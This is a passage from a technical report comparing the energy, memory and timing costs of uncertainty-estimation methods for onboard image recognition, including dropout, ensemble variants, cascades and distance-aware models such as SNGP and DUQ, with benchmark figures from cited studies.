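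An ensemble is harder to batch than dropout. Dropout passes use the same weights, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to every copy of the image. Each ensemble member has its own weights, and the chip has to fetch them all. But batching weakens dropout's memory advantage, because the activations of all T passes must be in memory at once.

### Why the energy cost remains

T passes need T times as many multiplications whether they run one after another or as a batch. Batching can only reduce overhead, such as the power the chip draws while parts of it sit idle and the energy it uses to fetch weights. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that larger batches cut the energy per unit of output from language models by a factor of three to five, after which the saving levelled off as the processor filled up. If batching cut the energy per pass by a factor of four, ten dropout passes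 would still use 2.5 times the energy of one. A batch of ten would probably save less than that, because some of the language models were still becoming more efficient at batches of several hundred.

Very small networks are an exception. *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025) tested models on a Jetson Orin Nano that were too small to make full use of its graphics processor. At batch size 1, starting operations took most of the time, and batches of 32 or more cut the energy per sample by a factor of up to 20. For such a network, ten dropout passes in a batch could take little more time or energy than one.

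Batching also increases power draw. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) measured 4.75 watts for ResNet-50 on an Orin Nano at batch size 1 and 6.17 watts at batch size 16, and no test exceeded about 7 watts. Delay is therefore a poor guide to energy. In *CARB* (2026), configurations with large batches and a busy processor took 11.2 times as long as those with small batches and a mostly idle processor, but used 35.4 times the energy. A developer who uses a batched timing to show that dropout is practical onboard should also report the energy per image.

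### Smaller computers

Less powerful processors have little idle capacity for a batch to use, so running time follows the formulas closely. Rock, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications*, ran a network that outlines human bodies on the main processor of a Jetson Nano, an older and weaker module than the Orin Nano. One pass took 0.9 seconds, a three-member ensemble 2.7 and three dropout samples 2.8.

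Qendro, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, used the Jetson Nano and the more powerful TX2 to recognize human activities from motion sensors and spoken words from audio. Dropout took 20 to 28 times as long as their own single-pass method, and ensembles took 2 to 8 times as long. They tested dropout with up to 30 passes and ensembles with at most 10 members, so the difference does not show that ensembles take less time per pass. Their single-pass method took up to 20 percent longer than a plain network. With that 20 percent included, the formulas predict ratios of about 25 for 30 passes and 8 for 10 members, in line with the measurements.

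Memory ran short sooner than the formulas suggest. With five ensemble members, the Nano began to rely heavily on swapping, which uses slow storage as overflow for its 4 gigabytes of memory. Each network had only five layers, so the weights alone are unlikely to have filled the memory. The software needed to run the networks probably took up much of it. An evaluator should therefore measure the memory in use rather than estimate it from the size of the weight files.

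Klein timed a ten-member ensemble of digit-reading networks on two Arm processors of the kind found in small computers, and it took ten times as long as one network. For a batch of 128 images, the ensemble took 81.69 milliseconds and the single network 8.17 on the slower processor, compared with 25.49 and 2.55 on the faster one. Klein had first tuned the code with a compiler, software that translates the network into instructions for a specific chip. Without tuning, one network took 26.50 milliseconds on the faster processor, slightly longer than the whole tuned ensemble. If a developer rejects an ensemble based on timings from untuned code, the evaluator should ask for the tuned figure.

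A microcontroller may not have enough memory for an ensemble. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 64 kilobytes of working memory and 256 kilobytes of flash memory, which stores the program and weights. Three copies of an 80-kilobyte network, for example, would leave only 16 kilobytes of that flash for everything else. One small network for recognizing objects in tiny colour images fitted on the microcontroller, but a deep ensemble of such networks did not, and neither did a more compact ensemble built from the intermediate outputs of one network. Both ensembles fitted for the simpler task of recognizing spoken keywords.

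Dropout would avoid the extra weights, but Lamaakal and colleagues left it out of their microcontroller timings because it needs a special software module that they considered impractical on such chips. Dropout's advantage in the memory formula therefore applies only to microcontrollers whose software can run it.

### How many passes are enough

Using fewer passes is the most direct way to reduce computation, provided that the uncertainty score stays useful. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that sampling methods such as dropout introduce sampling error. If the outputs of single passes have a standard deviation of σ, the average of T independent passes has a standard deviation of σ/√T. Going from 10 passes to 40 therefore halves the random error but takes four times the computation.

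Once the error from using a limited number of passes is small compared with the difference in uncertainty scores between familiar and unfamiliar objects, more passes hardly change which objects score as more uncertain. More passes also do not help when every pass confidently gives an unfamiliar object the same wrong label.

Two studies that varied the number of dropout passes show that the gains can level off differently. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to mark blood vessels in retinal images. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a wrongly marked pixel gets a higher uncertainty score than a correctly marked one. Qendro and colleagues reported the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident wrong answers, so lower is better.

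| Dropout passes | Maganti: AUROC for errors | Maganti: time per image | Qendro: activity, phones and watches | Qendro: activity, body sensors | Qendro: spoken words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | – | 30.14 | 12.31 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.24 s | 8.01 | 9.38 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.47 s | 5.58 | 8.38 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.832 | 0.93 s | – | – | – |
| 30 | 0.838 | 1.42 s | 4.13 | 2.28 | 1.08 |

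In Maganti's test, going from 5 to 10 passes raised the AUROC by 0.025, while going from 10 to 30 tripled the time but added only 0.002. Maganti recommends 10 passes for real-time use. In tests by Qendro and colleagues, the score on spoken-word data had also nearly levelled off by 10 passes, but most of the improvement on body-sensor data came after 10.

Ensembles show a similar pattern. Maganti's AUROC rose from 0.803 with two members to 0.833 with five, while the time per image rose from 1.37 to 3.90 seconds. In the work by Qendro and colleagues, increasing an ensemble from five members to ten reduced the penalty from 7.98 to 3.60 on the body-sensor data, but only from 1.18 to 1.08 on spoken words.

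The useful number of passes is different for other tasks. *Query2Uncertainty* found 12 passes no better than 6. In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025), which estimates how a vehicle's sensors are positioned relative to one another, the gains were clear up to about 25 passes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found no significant difference between 50, 200 and 500 passes when sorting items into two classes, but all three counts are far above what a small onboard computer could run.

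Maganti's result is weak support for a ten-pass rule in military recognition. The test set had only 20 images, and the task was to find misclassified pixels in a familiar kind of image, not to detect unfamiliar objects. Maganti applied dropout at a single point, just before the last layer. A network with dropout in many layers may vary more between passes and so need more of them. The AUROC also varied for reasons other than the number of passes. At 30 passes, it was 0.838 in the comparison of pass counts but 0.722 in Maganti's main comparison, a much larger difference than that between 5 and 30 passes.

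AUROC can also level off at fewer passes than performance at the fielded threshold does. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold depends on the few familiar objects with the highest scores. With few passes, some of those scores are high only by chance, which raises the threshold, so more unfamiliar objects go undetected.

An evaluator can find how many passes a given model needs with one long run on a workstation. The run might put each familiar and unfamiliar test image through 50 dropout passes and save every output. The evaluator can then recompute the score from random subsets of 2, 5, 10 and 20 outputs to see how the detection rate changes at the required false-alarm rate.

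Each number of passes needs its own threshold. The variance of T outputs around their own mean averages (T − 1)/T of the true variance, which is 80 percent for 5 passes and 97 percent for 30. The random error in the score also changes with the number of passes. A threshold chosen with 30 passes on a workstation will therefore not give the same false-alarm rate on a drone that can run only five.

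## Making repeated passes cheaper

Running fewer passes does not reduce the computation each one needs. An engineer can reduce the load further by reusing computation between passes, spreading the passes over several video frames, or running extra passes only on doubtful images. Reuse tends to weaken the uncertainty score, because the score measures how much the passes' outputs differ, and outputs that come from mostly shared computation have less room to differ.

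### Dropout in the last layers only

The simplest change is to turn dropout on only near the network's output. *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification* (2020) describes a method that, on the first pass, saves the input to the first active dropout layer. Each later pass starts from that saved input, so the earlier layers run only once. Rock and colleagues use the same shortcut and choose how many layers have dropout, counting back from the output.

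If the layers before the first active dropout layer take time f and the rest take time g, then T passes take f + T × g. Suppose one pass takes 27 milliseconds. If the repeated part takes 1 millisecond of that, ten passes take 36 milliseconds instead of 270; if it takes 10, they take 117. The saving depends on where the first dropout layer sits. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) explores several positions, including the last layer before the output and directly after the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features. Dropout after the backbone has a larger effect on the features but leaves more layers to repeat.

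Published measurements of dropout do not always include the saving from reusing the earlier layers. Sudhakar and colleagues applied dropout only in the decoder, yet ten samples added almost exactly as much energy use as a ten-member ensemble. This suggests that they reran the whole network for each sample. If a developer rejects dropout as too slow, the evaluator should ask whether the test reused the earlier layers.

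The drawback is that every pass starts from the same features. If the early layers give a harvester the features of a truck, dropout in the last layer can only vary how strongly the network links those features to "truck". Gillis and Trappenberg report that last-layer dropout clearly improves on plain softmax but recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout or a deep ensemble. Awais and colleagues used a form of last-layer dropout in their ship-recognition tests, where it did no better than guessing.

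An engineer can also train several output heads on one shared backbone and use each head as an ensemble member. The heads need no random numbers. Splitting the network earlier allows more diversity among the heads but adds weights and arithmetic.

### Ensembles that share weights

An "efficient" ensemble may reduce memory use, arithmetic or only training time. Snapshot ensembles, for example, reduce training time by saving copies of one network at several points during a single training run, but the onboard computer still has to store and run every copy.

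BatchEnsemble mainly saves memory. All members share one weight matrix W per layer, and member m has two short lists of numbers, r_m and s_m, that rescale it:

weight(i, j) for member m = W(i, j) × r_m(i) × s_m(j).

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Four separate copies would need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 266,240. The computer still has to run the layer for every member, so the energy saving is small. Sudhakar and colleagues found that ten BatchEnsemble members added 2 megabytes of memory and 1,580 millijoules per image, compared with 1,245 megabytes and 1,857 millijoules for a deep ensemble.

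The members may also be too alike to be useful. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was 0.924 for a deep ensemble, 0.893 for a single network and 0.888 for BatchEnsemble. On the unfamiliar images, a measure of disagreement between members was 0.277 for the deep ensemble and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. In a separate test on handwritten digits, BatchEnsemble's members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same answers. Zamyatin and colleagues note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with larger networks and much longer training, but they attribute much of that gain to the larger networks. Onboard networks are usually small, so the weaker result may be more relevant to them.

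Masksembles is a compromise between dropout and a deep ensemble. Before training, the developer creates a fixed set of masks, each of which switches off a different set of units. In use, the computer runs the network once per mask. A setting S controls how much the masks overlap. Of the units kept by at least one of two masks, a fraction of about 1/(2S − 1) is kept by both. At S = 1 the masks are identical, and at S = 3 the overlap is about a fifth. Fixed masks make testing easier because the same image always gets the same score.

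In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) found that their method and a four-member deep ensemble both reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the same pair of datasets. Dropout scored 0.92 and a single network 0.91. The Masksembles model was 2.3 times the size of the single network, compared with four times for the ensemble, but it still needed four runs per image.

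Packed-Ensembles can save arithmetic as well as memory. It splits the channels of each layer into groups, one for each member, so several narrow networks run side by side in one pass. A network half as wide has about a quarter of the weights per layer, so four half-width members need about as much arithmetic and memory as one full-width network. Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, then divided each member's channels into two groups, which reduced both again. They compared four-member versions of these methods, also with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones. ResNet-18 is a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

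| Method | Weights, ResNet-18 (millions) | Multiply-adds, ResNet-18 (billions) | AUROC, ResNet-18 | AUROC, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.2 | 0.56 | 0.897 | 0.919 |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.2 | 2.22 | 0.878 | 0.913 |
| Masksembles | 11.2 | 2.22 | 0.895 | 0.922 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 8.2 | 0.48 | 0.913 | 0.952 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.7 | 2.22 | 0.913 | 0.947 |

Packed-Ensembles matched or slightly beat the deep ensemble with less arithmetic than a single network. Masksembles barely improved on the single network, perhaps because Laurent and colleagues kept it the same size. The unfamiliar images were house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so these results provide little evidence of how well the methods would help tell one model of truck from another.

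The advantage of Packed-Ensembles disappeared on ImageNet, a harder task with 1,000 classes. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) tested Laurent and colleagues' own ResNet-50 models and measured coverage, the share of images a model can accept while keeping the error rate among accepted images at 5 percent. Coverage was 53.7 percent for Packed-Ensembles, 54.2 percent for a single network and 57.5 percent for a two-member deep ensemble. This version of Packed-Ensembles had wider members and used 2.3 times the single network's arithmetic. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ResNet-50 has less spare capacity to divide among members on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A very small onboard detector may also have little spare capacity, so the CIFAR-10 results may not carry over to it.

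*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) has ensemble members share even more of their parameters. The members differ only in the normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers and hold about 1 percent of the network's parameters. An engineer can freeze the other weights of a trained network and retrain only these layers for each member, so the method is attractive for a network already in service.

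Ahmed and colleagues describe the method as needing one forward pass, with the same delay as a single network. That pass processes a batch of M copies of the image, so the convolutions need M times the arithmetic, and the delay stays the same only if the chip has enough idle capacity. The evidence on detection is also indirect, because they report that average uncertainty rose more on unfamiliar images than with a deep ensemble but give no AUROC. A higher average does not show how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap. BatchEnsemble's members share nearly as much and turned out almost identical, so an evaluator should check how often this method's members disagree.

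An early-exit ensemble gets several predictions from one pass by attaching extra classifiers at intermediate layers. These early classifiers use simpler features than the final one, which gives the ensemble some diversity, but they need extra layers to be accurate enough. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) reports that an early-exit ensemble for CIFAR-10 was 270 kilobytes too large for a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of flash memory, while a two-member deep ensemble was only 1.9 kilobytes too large.

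Their own design, QUTE, uses early classifiers only during training. Before each batch of training images, the software copies weights from the early classifiers into extra classifiers at the end of the network. After training, the developer deletes the early classifiers. The remaining network fit on the small microcontroller. On a larger one that could hold all three designs, QUTE took 31 percent less time than the early-exit ensemble and 47 percent less than the deep ensemble.

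Ghanathe and Wilton also measured how well each method separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. The AUROC was 0.88 for a plain network, 0.90 for the early-exit ensemble, 0.91 for QUTE and 0.92 for the deep ensemble. On spoken words, QUTE and the deep ensemble both scored 0.91, only 0.01 above the plain network.

### One pass per video frame

Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene. A system can therefore run one ensemble member on each frame and compare the results across frames. Sudhakar and colleagues use this idea in Uncertainty from Motion*, their method for networks that estimate depth. It has five steps for each frame:

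1. Run one network once to estimate the depth at every pixel. The members of an ensemble take turns, and with dropout each frame gets a new random selection. A single fixed network also works.
2. Group neighbouring pixels into patches and represent each patch as a 3D Gaussian, a blob with a position, size and orientation.
3. Use the camera's movement to calculate where the blobs stored from earlier frames should appear in the new image. Pair each new blob with the stored ones that it overlaps there.
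4. Measure the distance between the paired blobs in 3D. A large distance means that the network has put the same surface in two different places. Add the distance to a running average and merge the blobs.
5. For each pixel, look up the average disagreement of nearby blobs. If the network also estimates the noise in its own predictions, add that estimate.

The test used 100 indoor video sequences from a dataset that the networks had not trained on. With one fixed network that estimated its own noise, the method's calibration error was 24 to 28 percent lower than a ten-member ensemble's, depending on the measure. The uncertainty estimate used 3 percent of the ensemble's energy and 0.02 percent of its memory. Most of the improvement came from comparing predictions across frames rather than across models. On one measure, comparing frames cut the fixed network's calibration error from 0.24 to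 0.13. Rotating through ten ensemble members lowered it only to 0.12 and required keeping all ten sets of weights in memory.

The method assumes that the scene is static and that the system knows the camera's position. A moving vehicle in the scene breaks the first assumption because it is in a different place in each frame, so the blobs don't match even if every depth estimate is correct. The second assumption may fail on a drone that has lost satellite navigation. When Sudhakar and colleagues added errors to the camera's position and rotation, the uncertainty estimates got worse but remained good if the errors were modest. The frames also have to overlap, so a fast turn would leave less to compare.

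Another weakness, which matters more for unfamiliar objects, is that there is no disagreement to measure if the network makes the same mistake in every frame. Both the ensemble and Uncertainty from Motion* remained overconfident on outdoor scenes so different from the training data that almost every prediction was wrong.

Using the idea for recognition would mean tracking an object and comparing its labels across frames. Tracking would allow for moving targets, but the tracker might confuse two vehicles that pass each other, and labels might change simply because a vehicle turned. At 30 frames a second, collecting results from ten members would take a third of a second, in which a drone at 20 metres per second travels 6.7 metres. That delay may be acceptable if the flag has a later deadline than the label.

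### Extra members only on doubtful images

A cascade runs one network from an ensemble on every image and runs more of them only when the first result is uncertain. Usually, a cascade sends every image whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold to the next network. Xia and Bouganis send only images whose uncertainty falls in a window around the threshold for rejecting a prediction. A second network is most likely to change the decision for these images, because an image far above the threshold would probably be rejected anyway and one far below it would probably be accepted.

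Each ensemble had two members. The window contained 20 percent of familiar images, half on each side of the threshold, so the average amount of arithmetic rose by 20 percent instead of doubling. The tests included ResNet-50 on ImageNet, run on a server processor.

| Method | Coverage at 5 percent error | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 39.7 ms |
| Two-member cascade | 57.0% | 50.6 ms |
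| Full two-member ensemble | 57.5% | 84.2 ms |

A developer could instead use the extra arithmetic to run one larger network. Xia and Bouganis tested this alternative with two families of efficient networks, EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, each in five sizes. In rejecting wrong answers on familiar classes, full ensembles did better than single networks that used the same amount of arithmetic at the upper end of the range, but slightly worse at the lower end. Cascades did better than single networks across the whole range. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks had about the same coverage as one EfficientNet-B4, with less than 30 percent of the arithmetic.

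Enlarging a single network did not reliably improve its detection of unfamiliar images and sometimes made it worse, while adding a second network to form an ensemble reliably helped. The case for ensembles is therefore stronger for detecting unfamiliar objects than for catching ordinary errors. But small onboard networks are at the lower end of the size range, so an evaluator should ask for a comparison between the ensemble and a single network that uses the same amount of computation.

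The average run time of a cascade can be misleading because the worst case may be much longer. Suppose the first pass takes 27 milliseconds and the extra members take another 252, as in the measurements on the Jetson AGX Orin. If 10 percent of frames need the extra members, the average is 27 + 0.1 × 252, or about 52 milliseconds, but each of those frames still takes 279. At 30 frames a second, the system has about 33 milliseconds per frame, so even the average is too slow. To keep the average within that limit, the system could run the extra members on only about 2.5 percent of frames.

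Doubtful frames also tend to cluster, because consecutive frames show the same objects. If a drone flies over a column of unfamiliar vehicles, every frame may trigger the extra members. One second of such video would take 8.4 seconds to process, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 167 metres in that time. The energy per frame would rise from an average of about 390 millijoules to about 2,060, and the chip would get hotter.

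Xia and Bouganis saw a milder version of this problem. When half the test images were unfamiliar, more of them fell inside the window, and in some tests the cascade lost its advantage over a single larger network. They restored the advantage by resetting the window using scores from the new mixture of images. This needs no labels, but the system must first collect enough images, so it does not help in the first seconds over a new area.

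A designer can limit the worst case by capping the number of extra checks per second. For example, the FastDepth network on the same board leaves time for five ten-member checks a second. The system then needs a rule for doubtful frames beyond the cap, and the cautious choice is to withhold the label. An evaluator can test the rule with a video in which every frame is doubtful.

A cap does not help when the first network is confidently wrong. If the network labels a harvester "truck" with 99 percent confidence, the image falls outside the window and the other members never run. A distance-aware score might therefore be a better first check than softmax.

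### Low-precision arithmetic and special hardware

Low-precision arithmetic stores and multiplies numbers with fewer bits. Weights at 8 bits take a quarter of the memory of weights at 32 bits, so four 8-bit ensemble members fit in the space of one 32-bit network. But a developer would normally convert a single network to 8 bits as well, so an ensemble of five would still need five times the arithmetic. Rounding can also change the uncertainty scores, especially if the members differ only slightly. The evaluator should therefore choose the threshold and measure detection using the converted network.

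Dropout also needs a supply of random numbers. An FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, could generate them while it does the other arithmetic. That would hide the sampling delay but not remove the repeated passes.

In-memory computing could reduce the energy of each pass. An ordinary processor uses much of its energy moving weights between memory and the arithmetic units. An in-memory chip multiplies where it stores the weights, often with analog electrical signals. Ahmed and colleagues describe earlier designs that combine this approach with spintronic devices, which use magnetism to store data and can also supply the randomness for dropout. Those designs use one bit per weight, which cuts the memory for weights by a factor of 32.

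Ahmed and colleagues also describe how their ensemble would run on an in-memory chip. The chip would do the multiplications in analog and convert the results to digital signals, which a small switch would then send to one member's normalization layer. Such chips have difficulty processing batches, so the members would run one after another and the ensemble would lose its single-pass advantage. They give no measurements from a manufactured chip. Analog circuits add noise that can vary with temperature and from chip to chip, which could shift the uncertainty scores as well as the labels.

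The methods in this section differ in how directly their developers measured the savings.

| Method | Basis of the cost figures |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty from Motion* | Measured on a Jetson AGX Orin and on a small robot car with a Raspberry Pi 5 |
| QUTE | Measured on two microcontrollers |
| Two-member cascade | Measured on a server processor and a data-centre graphics processor |
| Packed-Ensembles, CIFAR-10 table | Multiply-adds counted by software |
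| Tiny-Deep Ensemble | Time and memory relative to one network, with no device named |

The robot car is the closest of these to a fielded system. A camera chip with a built-in accelerator ran a low-precision version of FastDepth, and two cores of the Raspberry Pi's main processor ran Uncertainty from Motion*. The car processed 30 frames a second, and the uncertainty estimate used 63 millijoules per frame, or about 1.9 watts. The test shows that the method can run on a small computer. It took place in a laboratory with stationary objects and a motion-capture system, so it doesn't show how well the method would work outdoors with moving vehicles.

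## Replacing repeated passes with one distance-aware pass

A distance-aware model gets its uncertainty score from one forward pass by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The features are the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. Measuring the distance takes little computing, but it is useful only if the features of unfamiliar objects lie far from those of the training images, which ordinary training does not ensure.

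### Feature collapse

Suppose a network learns to tell tanks from trucks by looking for a turret. It may discard cab shape and wheel count because they do not affect its training score. A combine harvester has no turret, so the network may give it features similar to a truck's. Researchers call this failure feature collapse. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that it makes detecting unfamiliar inputs from high-level features impossible. If a harvester and a truck have the same features, any score computed from those features is the same for both.

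Even if the features stay apart, an ordinary output layer bases its confidence on their distance from the boundary between classes, not from the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) showed this in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* by training 12-layer networks to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of 500 points each on a plane, then testing them on a third cluster absent from training. A ten-member ensemble and ten dropout passes were uncertain near the boundary between the crescents but confident about the third cluster. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, was uncertain about the third cluster.

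Liu and colleagues also worked out that when an input is far from the training data and the model has no information about the right answer, the best guard against the worst case is to give every class equal probability. They add that this is too cautious when the unfamiliar object resembles a known class, such as a pickup truck for a network trained on trucks. The label "truck" may then still be useful alongside the flag.

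### The two-sided distance condition

To avoid feature collapse, the distance between two images' features should reflect the distance between the images themselves. For any two images x₁ and x₂, the condition is

L₁ × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x₁, x₂),

where d is the distance between the images, h(x) is the list of features, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound keeps different images apart, which rules out feature collapse. The upper bound stops a little sensor noise from causing a large change in the features.

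Residual networks such as ResNet-50 can approximate the condition with little computation. Each residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g changes by at most α times the change in its input, with α below 1, then each block can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction α. After n blocks, the distance is between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ times its original value.

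ResNet-50 has 16 such blocks. With α = 0.1, the distance would stay between 0.19 and 4.6 times its original value. With α = 0.5, the limits are 0.000015 and 657, which rule out very little.

Spectral normalization is the usual way to limit α. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. At every training step, the software estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a limit c, scales the weights down to bring the norm to c. The developer has to tune c, because a tight limit pushes each block towards copying its input, which reduces accuracy, and a loose limit gives a weak guarantee.

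The result is approximate for other reasons too. The proof assumes that every layer has as many outputs as inputs, but ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image to 2,048 features, so it must discard information. For convolutional layers, software often normalizes the layer's flattened weights. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) distinguishes this from normalizing the full convolution, so the true stretch may differ from c. Postels and colleagues say exact methods for such layers take too much computation.

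Spectral normalization seems to preserve distances in practice. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) tested it on eight uncertainty methods, using a score that equals 1 when nearby inputs keep their relative distances. The score rose by 0.15 to 0.35 for all eight. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, left the score unchanged, so smaller weights alone do not explain the gain. Uncertainty estimates also improved for the four methods that derive them from a single network's features.

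### SNGP step by step

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian-process output layer.

A Gaussian process compares a new image with every training image. SNGP's measure of similarity between two images is exp(−distance²/2), where the distance is between their features. It is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. An exact calculation would need a table with one row and one column for each training image, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of images. SNGP replaces the table with one of fixed size. Leaving out a scale factor, the procedure is:

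1. Train the hidden layers with spectral normalization.
2. Turn the features h into D random Fourier features, φ = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b). The software draws the numbers in W and b at random once and never trains them. Multiplying two images' φ values together and adding up the products gives approximately their similarity.
3. Compute each logit as a weighted sum of the φ values. These weights train together with the rest of the network.
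4. In the last round of training, add up Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ over the training images, then invert the result once to get the covariance matrix Σ. Here I is the identity matrix, τ is a constant and pᵢ is the predicted probability for image i. This is the formula for two classes.
5. In use, compute the variance v = φᵀΣφ for the new image.
6. Divide the logits by √(1 + πv/8) and apply softmax as usual.

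The covariance matrix summarizes which combinations of random features the training images covered. The value of v is small if many training images resemble the new one and stays near its maximum if none do.

An ambiguous training image reduces the variance around it about 25 times as much as a clear one, because the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model is split 50/50 on an image but only 0.0099 when it is 99 percent confident.

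The table shows what step 6 does to logits of 6, 1 and 0 for truck, tank and carrier.

| Variance | Logits divided by | Truck share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 99% |
| 20 | 2.98 | 76% |
| 100 | 6.35 | 54% |

Far from the training data, the logits also shrink towards zero, which brings the shares closer to a third each. Liu and colleagues also tried drawing random logits from the predicted distribution and averaging the results. This repeats only the softmax, not the whole network, and worked about equally well. They suggest the formula in step 6 for onboard use, where sampling may take too much computation.

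Because the random features use cosines, which repeat, they can make the uncertainty ripple where there are no training data. This happened in a test with one input variable, while an exact Gaussian process had no such ripples. Evaluators should therefore test objects at a range of distances from the trained classes rather than assume the farthest are always the easiest to detect.

Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP's two components separately. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

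| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Plain network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian-process layer only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100; house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| Chatbot requests; requests outside its services | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| DNA of known bacteria; unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

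On photographs, the output layer accounts for nearly all the gain. On CIFAR-100, the full SNGP method outperformed the output layer alone by less than the variation between training runs. Spectral normalization made a clearer difference on text and DNA. For image recognition, a developer should therefore show that spectral normalization improves detection before accepting the limits it places on the network's design.

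These figures use the highest softmax probability as the score. Switching to K / (K + Σ exp(logits)), where K is the number of classes, raised the CIFAR-10 result to 0.984. Changing the score helped more than replacing the plain network with SNGP, and it adds almost no computation.

### What the extra layer costs

Liu and colleagues used 1,024 random features, so the covariance matrix has about 1.05 million entries and takes up 4.2 megabytes at 32 bits per entry. Computing one variance takes about a million multiply-adds, compared with roughly four billion for a ResNet-50 pass on a 224 by 224 image.

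The random matrix W needs more memory and arithmetic than the covariance. For ResNet-50's 2,048 features, W has 2.1 million entries, which take up 8.4 megabytes and require 2.1 million multiply-adds. Together, the two matrices add 12.6 megabytes but increase the arithmetic by less than 0.1 percent. That adds about 0.02 milliseconds to a 27-millisecond pass, although starting the extra operations may take longer.

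The extra memory matters more on small computers. ResNet-50's weights take 25 megabytes at 8 bits, and two 32-bit matrices would increase that by half. A microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of flash memory could not hold either matrix. With 128 random features, the covariance matrix would shrink to 66 kilobytes, but using fewer features makes the approximation of the similarity rougher.

In the 2020 version, Liu and colleagues gave each class its own covariance matrix, so memory and arithmetic grow with the number of classes.

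| Covariance matrices | Memory at 32 bits | Multiply-adds per image |
|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all classes | 4.2 MB | 1.05 million |
| One for each of 10 classes | 42 MB | 10.5 million |
| One for each of 1,000 classes | 4.2 GB | 1.05 billion |

Using a separate matrix for each class is practical with ten vehicle types. With 1,000 classes, the matrices would take up more than half of an Orin Nano's memory and increase ResNet-50's arithmetic by about a quarter.

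Separate matrices can also change the label. A shared variance divides every logit by the same number, so the top class stays on top. But suppose "truck" has a logit of 3.0 and a variance of 20, while "carrier" has a logit of 2.5 and a variance of 5. The adjusted logits are 1.0 for truck and 1.5 for carrier, so the label changes from truck to carrier. An evaluator should therefore check accuracy again after the adjustment.

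A detector also increases the computation because it scores many boxes per image. Computing a variance for 8,000 candidate boxes would take 8.4 billion multiply-adds, twice as many as running ResNet-50. If the software first discards all but 20 boxes, the total falls to 21 million.

### DUQ, DUE and DDU

Three related methods keep distances in the features but turn them into a score differently.

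| Method | How training preserves distances | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | Confidence after adjustment for variance |
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | Distance to the nearest class centre |
| DUE | Spectral normalization | Spread of a Gaussian process's prediction over the classes |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | Density of training features around the new image |

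Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) keeps a centre for each class, which it updates during training. The output for a class falls from 1 towards 0 as the image's distance from that class's centre increases. The outputs don't have to sum to one, so a harvester far from every centre can get low scores for truck, tank and carrier.

To preserve distances, DUQ adds a penalty when its output changes too much or too little as the input changes. The penalty greatly increases the computation needed for training but adds none in use. Training can also fail to converge, as Postels and colleagues found on CIFAR-100, where the centres became noisy because each class had only a few hundred images. Military datasets with few images per vehicle type may cause the same problem.

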